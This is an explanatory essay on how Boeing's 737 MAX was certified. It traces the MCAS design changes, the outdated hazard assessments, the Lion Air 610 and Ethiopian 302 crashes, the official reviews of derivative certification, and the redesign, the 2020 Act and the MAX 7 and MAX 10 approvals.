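It is debatable how small the gain would have been. Boeing's three remedies addressed the specific confusions that had already led to deaths, whereas the standard was meant to make alerts clear in failures nobody had yet encountered. The FAA had not required airlines to install two of those remedies on older 737s. AviationPros reported that MITRE called the exception "inherently flawed" and concluded that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate Boeing's cost estimate. This is a serious weakness because the decision depended on weighing cost against safety. Congress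 later prohibited the FAA from certifying airliners without certain alerting functions if the manufacturer applied on or after December 27, 2020 (Federal Register, 2025).

### What the pilots had instead

Boeing's other airliners color-code alerts by severity and show a message on a central screen that identifies the fault. A 737 pilot sees a warning light at the top of the instrument panel, then looks for the details among the switches, dials and lights on an overhead panel. 737 pilots therefore have to do more of the diagnosis themselves, though those who know the plane well may be used to it.

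On both accident flights, a faulty sensor falsely set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn that the airplane is close to a stall. The pilots could not silence it, and it continued throughout both flights. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also heard repeated warnings that they were too close to the ground and a loud clacking that signaled excessive speed, while lights indicated that their speed and altitude readings were unreliable.

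## How did MCAS enter service with an outdated safety assessment?

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing roughly quadrupled the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer. Boeing reconsidered the hazards and kept its original hazard rating, but it did not update the stabilizer system's safety assessment, which still described the weaker version. Some people at the FAA knew about the change, but the specialists best placed to question it may not have known.

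### Why the MAX needed MCAS

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing stalls. Pilots sense an approaching stall partly through the control column, and US standards do not allow the column to become easier to pull as the stall gets closer.

At high angles of attack, the housings of the MAX's larger engines produced lift ahead of the airplane's center of gravity, which tended to pitch the nose up. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, says Boeing discovered the problem during preliminary design. Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the MAX might not meet the standards for how hard a pilot must pull to tighten a turn. Boeing considered several remedies, then made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS,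 which pushed the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. According to KNKT, MCAS also helped the MAX handle enough like the NG to avoid simulator training.

A pilot normally raises or lowers the nose by moving the column, which controls the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. Holding the column in place is tiring, so the pilot trims the airplane by adjusting the stabilizer itself until the column needs no force to hold. Pilots can trim with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a large wheel beside the seat. If the electric trim motor malfunctions, they can disconnect it with two cutout switches.

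On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up, so Boeing suspended this protection whenever MCAS was active. As a result, a pilot's instinctive reaction to a dropping nose would no longer stop the stabilizer.

### The first version and its hazard rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for wind-up turns, in which a pilot turns more and more tightly at high speed. Test pilots fly them to demonstrate compliance, but airline pilots almost never do. MCAS would activate only when the plane was both at a high angle of attack and under the heavy load of a tight turn. It could then move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees nose-down, out of a possible 4.2 degrees.

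In late 2012, Boeing's pilots used a simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The severity of a failure determines how unlikely the manufacturer must make it:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds slightly to the crew's work | No numerical analysis required |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 |
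| Hazardous | Leaves the crew too busy or distressed to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so it did not have to carry out two more rigorous analyses required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. KNKT believed that the first analysis could have shown that a single faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

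Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as hazardous in more extreme conditions, such as a wind-up turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met the limit of 1 in 10 million for hazardous failures partly by assuming that the airplane would be in such conditions only one-thousandth of the time. This allowed the system itself a failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000. The panel objected that this was not standard practice and that the FAA had intended the one-thousandth figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculating reliability.

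### What Boeing expected pilots to do

The major rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement and could counter it with the column, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would then immediately trim away the remaining force and, if necessary, follow a memorized procedure.

FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognize a failure and three more before they respond. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have treated this delay as a prediction that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. In four seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer a little over one degree, at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that.

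The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. Part of it appeared in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond. Even so, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

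Boeing's simulations also made the failure easier to recognize than it would be in service. Boeing simulated it by moving the stabilizer directly. Its pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop, but they did not experience the stick shaker or the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also produce.

The original 0.6-degree limit offered some protection if the assumptions were wrong. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach the limit in just over two seconds and stop, so the stabilizer would move no further if a pilot took ten seconds to respond to a single activation than if the pilot took four.

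### How the function grew

Flight tests then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed with its flaps retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.) In March 2016, Boeing decided to make MCAS work in this situation too. An airplane stalling in straight flight does not experience the heavy load of a tight turn, so Boeing no longer required a heavy load for MCAS to activate. MCAS would now activate on angle of attack alone, provided the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

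The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it to 2.5 degrees at low speed, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high speed. MCAS needed about nine seconds to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees. A slow pilot response now mattered far more, because the stabilizer would keep moving long after the four seconds Boeing had allowed for pilots to respond.

The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Two flight control computers ran MCAS on alternate flights, each using the sensor on its own side. The left computer always ran it on the first flight after the airplane was powered up.

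MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It stopped if a pilot used the electric trim switches, but started again five seconds later if the sensor still indicated a high angle. Boeing assumed the pilot would have completely trimmed the airplane by then. If the pilot had undone only part of the movement, the next activation would start with the nose already trimmed too far down. Two full activations without correction could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit.

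When Boeing reconsidered the hazard, it rated a false activation at low speed as only minor. The high-speed case was more serious, but its movement limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept the overall rating at major. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing fully tested the low-speed case. According to one passage, pilots evaluated the maximum movement in a simulator, but according to another, Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and concluded that several would be no worse than one, because pilots would trim out each in turn.

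This rating made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. Each airplane has two sensors, so one failure in that time amounted to one per million sensor hours. That is well within the limit for a major failure, but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. A single failure is a weak basis for an estimate, and the wider 737 fleet had a better record. It had 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, which is roughly the hazardous limit. KNKT's main objection was that a hazardous failure should not depend on one sensor, whatever its failure rate. In the version of MCAS that Boeing designed after the crashes, both sensors must agree before the system activates.

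### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about the revision but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment. Before the certification flights, it briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the low-speed function and its 2.5-degree limit. It also gave the FAA an updated description of the flight control system. KNKT concluded that without a revised safety assessment, the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

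The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment also omitted the low-speed extension. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of documents for the NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers.

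The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing's authorized unit. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers, and the panel doubted that this was enough. Some of the engineers had little experience with the technical questions the MAX raised.

The FAA might have given MCAS more attention if it had treated the system as new. Boeing had already installed a function of the same name on a military tanker based on the 767, but the panel considered the MAX version different enough to be novel. On the MAX, Boeing used the stabilizer to change how the column felt, a purpose the regulations had never anticipated. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this, they would probably have required a formal paper on the issue. That paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could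 overpower the elevators.

Boeing also did not identify MCAS as subject to Section 25.1302, the standard for equipment that pilots use, so nobody designed tests to find out whether ordinary crews could cope if MCAS failed.

### Why MCAS left the pilot manual

Boeing began asking the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilot manual in March 2016, the same month it decided to extend the function. It also wanted to omit MCAS from the FAA's table of differences between the NG and the MAX.

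Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual had some basis in the regulations, which exclude information that is not directly related to airworthiness or is outside the crew's control. MCAS operated automatically, and Boeing did not expect pilots to encounter it in normal flight. If it malfunctioned, Boeing said, pilots could use a procedure they already knew. The FAA accepted the argument, though the minutes of its meetings with Boeing do not include the reasoning.

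The discussions did not cover what would happen if a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The argument also depended on pilots recognizing an MCAS failure as one they had trained for, even though they would not know that MCAS existed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA board responsible for training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge whether pilots needed to learn about it. The board's final July 2017 report left MCAS out of the table of differences.

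### Lion Air flight 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was a used part whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. The engineer did not record the readings from the installation test, and nobody noticed the error.

On the airplane's flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker activated. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the airplane was diving. After 12 MCAS activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker still active.

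The captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator system, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector, then released the airplane for its next flight.

An AOA DISAGREE alert might have led them to the sensor. The certified design showed this message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a supplier's software enabled it only on airplanes with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it was not a safety issue and planned to correct it in a later software update.

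Flight 610 left Jakarta at 06:20 the next morning with 189 people aboard. The captain's stick shaker activated as the nose lifted. Within about 40 seconds, the first officer reported that the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. He soon told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem.

The flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33, and MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds. The cockpit trim indicator, on which a lower number means more nose-down trim, fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The airplane lost about 600 feet. The captain had pulled back within two seconds, but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had finished. The crew also extended the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from operating.

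The crew retracted the flaps again at 06:25:27, with no recorded discussion of why. MCAS activated 21 times over about the next five minutes. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up, and he kept control. The first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had taken some time to find. The crew could not complete it because one step required steady flight. Air traffic controllers, who did not know this was an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes.

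At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. From then on, the nose-up corrections were too short:

| Local time | MCAS trimmed nose down for | Trim indicator afterward | Pull on first officer's column | First officer trimmed nose up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | Not given | 1 second |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 1 second, then 4 seconds |
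| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

Each brief correction also reset MCAS and allowed it to activate again. The first officer eventually pulled with 103 pounds of force, although the standards allow no more than 75 even for a short, two-handed effort. By 06:31:46 the airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. A ground-proximity warning sounded five seconds later, and MCAS activated once more just before the flight recorder stopped at 06:31:54.

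### The warnings between the crashes

On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the MAX's flight manual. If the stabilizer moved without a command, pilots were to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included the cutout switches. The directive did not name MCAS.

The procedure could stop MCAS, as the crew from Denpasar had shown. But KNKT pointed out that a false activation does not look like a typical runaway, in which the stabilizer moves continuously. MCAS stopped when pilots trimmed against it, then started again after five seconds. The stick shaker could also drown out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

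In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet if Boeing did not correct it, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later reported. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In the meantime, it relied on the directive to keep the risk acceptable, which meant relying on pilots to recognize the failure and follow the procedure in time.

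### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa in clear weather on March 10, 2019. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the takeoff as normal until 10 seconds after the pilots raised the nose, when the left angle-of-attack reading became wrong and the stick shaker activated.

MCAS began pushing the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. They trimmed against it and then used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was still well out of position. With the electric motor disconnected, they could not correct it using the manual wheel. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, so the airplane was flying very fast. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time. The airplane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all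 157 people aboard.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review explained that the manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. Pilots therefore need to restore the trim electrically before using the cutout switches, and the panel asked the FAA to check that the procedure emphasized this enough. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so it could not show how difficult recovery might be.

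The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13.

### The analysis behind the approval

The stabilizer safety assessment in place when the FAA certified the MAX in 2017 described a version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. On the airplanes delivered to airlines, MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees, then do so again. Boeing had reconsidered the hazards of the new version, but it had relied on high-speed results from the old one and on the same assumptions about pilots.

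Correcting the limit in the document would not alone have changed the hazard rating, because Boeing had already decided that it still held, but it would have given the FAA's flight-control specialists a reason to challenge that decision. They could have seen that two activations might move the stabilizer to the end of its travel, and asked what would happen if one faulty sensor caused both. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

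## Did derivative certification cause the crashes?

Derivative certification did not cause the crashes by itself. MCAS was new to the 737, so Boeing would have had to assess it whether the MAX was certified as a derivative or as a new type, and Boeing could have made the same mistakes on an all-new airplane. But derivative certification made those mistakes easier to miss. It drew attention away from the old sensors that MCAS relied on, and it let Boeing keep an older alerting system.

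People who blame the "derivative" sometimes mean the design and sometimes the certificate. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the chain of events began with the decision to update a half-century-old design. That is hard to dispute, since putting larger engines on a low airframe created the handling problem that MCAS was meant to solve. But with the same airframe and engines, Boeing would still have needed MCAS or some other remedy even under a new certificate.

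### What the official reviews concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule and that the process worked for discrete changes. But the panel thought the process did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or human factors (how people use and misread machines).

Boeing and the FAA followed the procedures, but nobody produced the analysis of the whole aircraft that the rule was meant to encourage. According to the panel, the rule was designed to work from the top down, starting from the presumption that a change affects the whole aircraft. Boeing instead presented each change separately and showed compliance one regulation at a time. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule, and some complained that the guidance was vague.

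In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process asked whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX and whether it would have produced a safer airplane. Every expert answered no to both. The committee reasoned that the FAA uses the same process for new and derivative airplanes, and that a new certificate would have made Boeing recertify the parts that were unchanged from the 737-800 and unaffected by the changes. It also cited the proven record of derivatives.

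This is a good argument about MCAS itself, which was already within the scope of the review. A wider review would not necessarily have been more thorough, and it might have left the FAA's few specialists with less time for each part. But the committee relied on the opinions of the people it interviewed, many of whom worked for the FAA or the industry. It did not evaluate the aircraft or test the assumptions behind the design. It also conceded much of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's criticism by recommending more attention to the connections between changed and unchanged parts, and to the combined effect of successive changes on pilots.

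The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put more weight on Boeing's conduct and the FAA's oversight. They blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty angle-of-attack data, both central to the two crashes. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

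None of this is specific to derivatives, because manufacturers also use delegation on new designs. However, Boeing could present MCAS, a new function, as part of an old one only because the MAX was a derivative. In a 2013 email, a Boeing employee recorded a plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system, an existing 737 function that adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes. The plan was meant to avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training, and an employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to it.

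The reviews also disagree about delegation. The Special Committee found that the FAA, which initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for itself, had chosen an appropriate level of involvement. The House Committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's position fits the evidence best. It found that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that in this case the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA.

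House staff saw two crashes of an airplane that complied with the rules as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The crashes are certainly evidence that compliance was not enough, but they do not show that requiring a new certificate would have produced a safer airplane.

### What the accident investigators found

Indonesian investigators (KNKT) listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, without ranking them. Five concern the airplane: Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its incomplete review of how a sensor failure would affect the cockpit, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the lack of guidance for crews, and an AOA DISAGREE message that did not work. The other four concern maintenance and crews. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, the engineer in Denpasar may not have tested it properly, and the previous crew's report was incomplete.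 The final crew could not manage the combination of alerts, MCAS activations and radio calls, partly because of weaknesses in flying and communication that instructors had noted in training.

Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302 attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's part. In the NTSB's view, the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures, and their inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust contributed to the crash. The NTSB also faulted the airline for not preparing its crews to apply the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also found that the crew's actions and poor coordination contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated.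 The Ethiopians suspected that an electrical fault caused the false reading, while the NTSB believed that the sensor had struck a foreign object, probably a bird.

These objections rule out certification as the only cause, but they do not excuse it. A safety assessment is supposed to allow for sensor failures and crew mistakes. The two airplanes had different sensor faults and different crews, yet MCAS turned each fault into a struggle for control. The Lion Air crew who survived the same failure the night before had a third pilot in the cockpit, and a manufacturer cannot assume one will be there.

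### Would current standards or a new certificate have caught the faults?

The redesign of MCAS is a partial test of whether derivative certification caused the crashes. In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) classified the redesign as neither substantial nor significant and approved it under the MAX's existing certification basis. The FAA had therefore approved both a dangerous version of MCAS and a much safer one under the same standards.

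What changed most was the scrutiny. The FAA delegated none of the findings on the redesign. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full-time, and it took over 22 months and 60,000 hours. By then, of course, everyone knew where to look, so the redesign cannot show what the FAA would have found in 2016 with the same resources. The faults also differ in how much the choice of certificate would have mattered:

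| Fault | Would current design standards have caught it? | Would a new certificate have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on one sensor | The main standard already applied | Possibly, by bringing the old sensors into the review |
| Outdated hazard analysis | The main standard already applied | Probably not, though the gap might have been easier to see |
| No MCAS entry in the pilot manual | Probably not | Probably not |
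| Confusing alerts | In part | In part, by requiring the current alerting standard |
| Too little training | No, because a separate process sets training | Only if it had also led to more training |

Once Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as major, a single sensor was acceptable whether the MAX was certified as a derivative or as an all-new airplane. Even as a derivative, the MAX had to meet the current version of Section 25.1309, the standard for system safety, but the guidance on how to meet it was much older. An advisory group had recommended an update in 2001, but the FAA had not finished the work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance". A manufacturer certifying an all-new airplane could have used the same guidance.

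A new certificate would have helped most with the connection between the sensors and MCAS. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the NG. They affected MCAS, but the panel noted that MCAS did not affect them. A review confined to changes and the areas they affect can overlook an old part that affects a new one, so the panel recommended adding such parts to the review. Under a new certificate, Boeing would have had to show that the sensors complied too.

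Even so, the existing rule gave Boeing and the FAA a reason to re-examine Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA's guidance calls for checking whether a change invalidates earlier proof of compliance, and the panel found that MCAS had invalidated those assumptions. Boeing had carried them over from earlier airplanes without formally validating them.

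Boeing also had an analysis of how failures could combine across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already catastrophic before MCAS was added, so Boeing did not update the analysis afterward. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a lesser failure, a false reading from one sensor, far more dangerous. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis for certification, but the company kept it as an internal document.

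The MCAS hazard analysis was outdated. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the system after Revision C of its software requirements, two revisions before the version the FAA certified. Manufacturers also change all-new airplanes during flight tests, and a new certificate would not have made Boeing reconsider its belief that high speed was the critical case.

The derivative route made the gap harder to see. Boeing revised the NG's hazard assessments instead of writing a new one for MCAS, and the panel thought Boeing had used the assessments more to document a finished design than to look for new hazards. Boeing also applied its modern method of tracing requirements and catching design errors only to the parts that changed.

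There is some evidence that a unified analysis would have found more hazards. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed MCAS as a whole after the crashes, they identified another possible computer failure. It was extremely remote, but it could make the stabilizer run away, and pilots would have had to counter it in time. Boeing added a monitor to detect the failure.

US regulations require the FAA-approved flight manual to contain the procedures for operating the aircraft safely, but FAA guidance allowed Boeing to put most of them in a separate operating manual, which the FAA does not approve. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft of that manual, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for making sure that specialists in every relevant field agreed. The same weakness could have affected a new design, but Boeing might have had less reason to leave MCAS out if it had not been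 trying to show that the MAX handled like the NG.

A new type certificate for the MAX would not automatically have required pilots to train in a simulator, because the type certificate and the pilot's type rating are separate decisions. The Boeing 757 and 767, for example, have different type certificates but share a pilot type rating.

The panel's criticism about cumulative effects is strongest on pilot training. The FAA had asked whether the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that its earlier derivatives offered no precedent for such an assessment and that FAA guidance did not call for one. The FAA accepted this in January 2016. Boeing was using regulators' treatment of earlier derivatives as a reason not to consider how far the MAX had moved from the NG. The FAA could have closed this gap by changing its training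 guidance, whether the MAX had an amended or a new type certificate.

The alerts are the only fault on the list that directly involves an older standard. Boeing argued that new alerts would confuse pilots, assuming that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But the panel pointed out that Air Canada had never bought a 737 before the MAX, and that the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. Consistency with the older airplane was of little use to such pilots.

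Under a new certificate, Boeing would have needed a formal exemption to avoid the current alerting standard. The clause on suppressing false alerts might have helped pilots whose stick shaker would not stop, but better alerts would not have kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer. The FAA evidently thought it could make the airplane safe without full compliance, because its list of standards for the redesign includes none of the four clauses it had excused Boeing from. The inoperative AOA DISAGREE message was a different problem, because the airplanes Boeing delivered did not match the design the FAA had approved.

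Applying a current standard also achieves little if nobody notices a violation. Derivative certification required the MAX to meet a 2007 standard that had not applied to earlier 737s. The standard requires enough separation between certain wires that one wiring failure cannot create a hazard. The FAA approved the MAX and found only after the crashes that its stabilizer trim wiring did not comply. The wiring played no part in either crash, but Boeing had to reroute it in 12 areas of the airplane.

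### The record of other derivatives

It would be unfair to judge derivative certification by the MAX alone, since most airliners in a long-running family are derivatives. An official defending the MAX's return to service made this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that many aircraft certified 30, 40 or 50 years ago were still flying with "a perfectly safe record" (openparliament.ca).

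"Perfectly" overstates the safety record of derivatives. All three fatal accidents that Boeing discussed when it sought the alerting exceptions involved derivatives: two 737 Classics and one 737 NG. Such accidents were rare for so large a fleet, but they show that derivatives had already had trouble with alerting, where Boeing wanted to keep an older standard.

The MAX's early record was far worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX had flown about 500,000 hours when the Lion Air airplane crashed. Even if every flight had lasted only an hour, one crash in that time would be at least five times the average rate, and the second crash came less than five months later. A rate based on so few crashes is imprecise, but bad luck is a poor explanation because the two crashes were so similar.

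The NG is the most useful comparison because it had the same angle-of-attack sensors, which had seldom caused false stall warnings across the 737 fleet. On an NG, a bad sensor could distract the crew with false warnings, but it could not make MCAS push the nose down, because the NG had no MCAS. On the MAX, Boeing gave a part with a good record a new role in which a failure had much worse consequences.

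The Special Committee noted that MCAS extended a speed trim system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. That record was good evidence about the original system, but little evidence about a version that could repeatedly move the stabilizer in response to one sensor. Similarly, the wider record of derivatives supports leaving proven parts alone, but it is limited evidence that the FAA would catch a dangerous interaction, because most of those airplanes may never have contained one.

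Certifying an aircraft as a new design does not guarantee that it is safe. Boeing's 787 was an all-new design, and regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two incidents involving its lithium-ion batteries. According to the House Committee, the NTSB found inadequate FAA oversight, flawed assumptions in Boeing's system safety assessment, and serious deficiencies that both the FAA and Boeing's authorized employees had missed.

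## What has aviation changed since the crashes?

Boeing has redesigned MCAS, the FAA requires MAX pilots to train in a simulator, and Congress has tightened the law on what manufacturers must disclose and what the FAA may delegate. The FAA has not amended the Changed Product Rule since the crashes. In July 2026, an industry committee finished its proposals for amending the rule, but they remain advice until the FAA adopts them.

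### The redesigned airplane

The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. Elias recounted that in November 2020 the FAA approved changes to the design and pilot training that let US airlines fly it again.

The FAA's 2020 summary of its review describes three main changes to MCAS. First, the flight control computers now compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than a calculated threshold, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight and alert the crew. A 21-degree error, like the one on the Lion Air airplane, would disable it. Second, MCAS can act only once each time the airplane reaches a high angle of attack. Third, Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that a pilot can still control the nose with the column alone. Any one of these changes would probably have given the crews of both accident flights a much better chance of surviving.

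Before flying the MAX, pilots must complete new training, including the simulator practice that Boeing had worked to avoid. In the simulator, they see MCAS activate near a stall, respond to a runaway stabilizer, turn the manual trim wheel at different speeds and handle a false angle-of-attack reading on takeoff.

The redesign did not include a switch to silence a stick shaker that activated falsely. Canadian and European regulators approved a procedure for disabling it, but a permanent remedy did not come until a later act of Congress.

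### What the 2020 Act requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions address specific failures in the MAX's certification.

The Act requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA "safety-critical information". This includes the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that can operate essential flight controls, or change the airplane's path or speed, without a command from the crew. Manufacturers must also disclose any handling problem that they need software to correct, and report changes to these systems during development. The manuals must describe each such system and tell pilots how to respond if it malfunctions. MCAS fits the Act's description of these systems almost exactly, so Boeing could not have left it out of the manual under the Act and would have had to submit a safety assessment of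 it.

The Act requires the FAA to review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before delegating compliance findings on any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the task is routine. This provision would have covered MCAS, because Boeing rated a false activation as hazardous in extreme maneuvers. But a feature could still fall outside the provision if the manufacturer underestimated the severity of its failure in all conditions.

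The Act also makes it unlawful to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work. Manufacturers must operate a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. Congress also repealed two 2018 provisions that, as Elias explained, had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

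The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, which Boeing and the agency had been issuing in alternating weeks. The decision concerned production quality, not Boeing's role in approving new designs.

The FAA has also finished its long-delayed update of Section 25.1309, the system safety standard, and its accompanying guidance. The update took effect in September 2024. It applies to new designs by default, but a manufacturer changing an older airplane can still ask for an exception.

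### The alerting exemption and the retrofit

The Act originally barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 27, 2022, unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide which problem to deal with first. Boeing was still trying to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest MAX models, and neither had such a system. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts on every MAX.

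In late December 2022, Congress tied the requirement to the date of the manufacturer's application instead of the date of FAA approval. The requirement now covered only aircraft whose applications were made on or after December 27, 2020, and Boeing had applied for both models earlier. Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system* describes this as an exemption that gave Boeing more time to develop an alternative.

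In return, Congress required two improvements on the entire MAX fleet. The first is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other flight data as a check on the two physical sensors. The second is a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the deadlines are counted from the approval of the MAX 10. Starting one year after that approval, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without both improvements. Starting three years after the approval, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them.

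The FAA approved the MAX 7 first, on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerting. It had also required Boeing to update the flight-control software and the alerting system, and to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

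The FAA then approved the MAX 10 on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), it was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. "Full" is misleading because Congress had exempted the MAX 10 from the Act's alerting standard. The approval set the two deadlines at October 2027 for newly built airplanes and October 2029 for those already in service.

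Boeing says it will install the enhanced angle-of-attack system across the in-service fleet (*Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9*, 2026). The FAA plans to monitor the retrofit of US-registered airplanes, so regulators elsewhere will have to make sure that their airlines carry it out.
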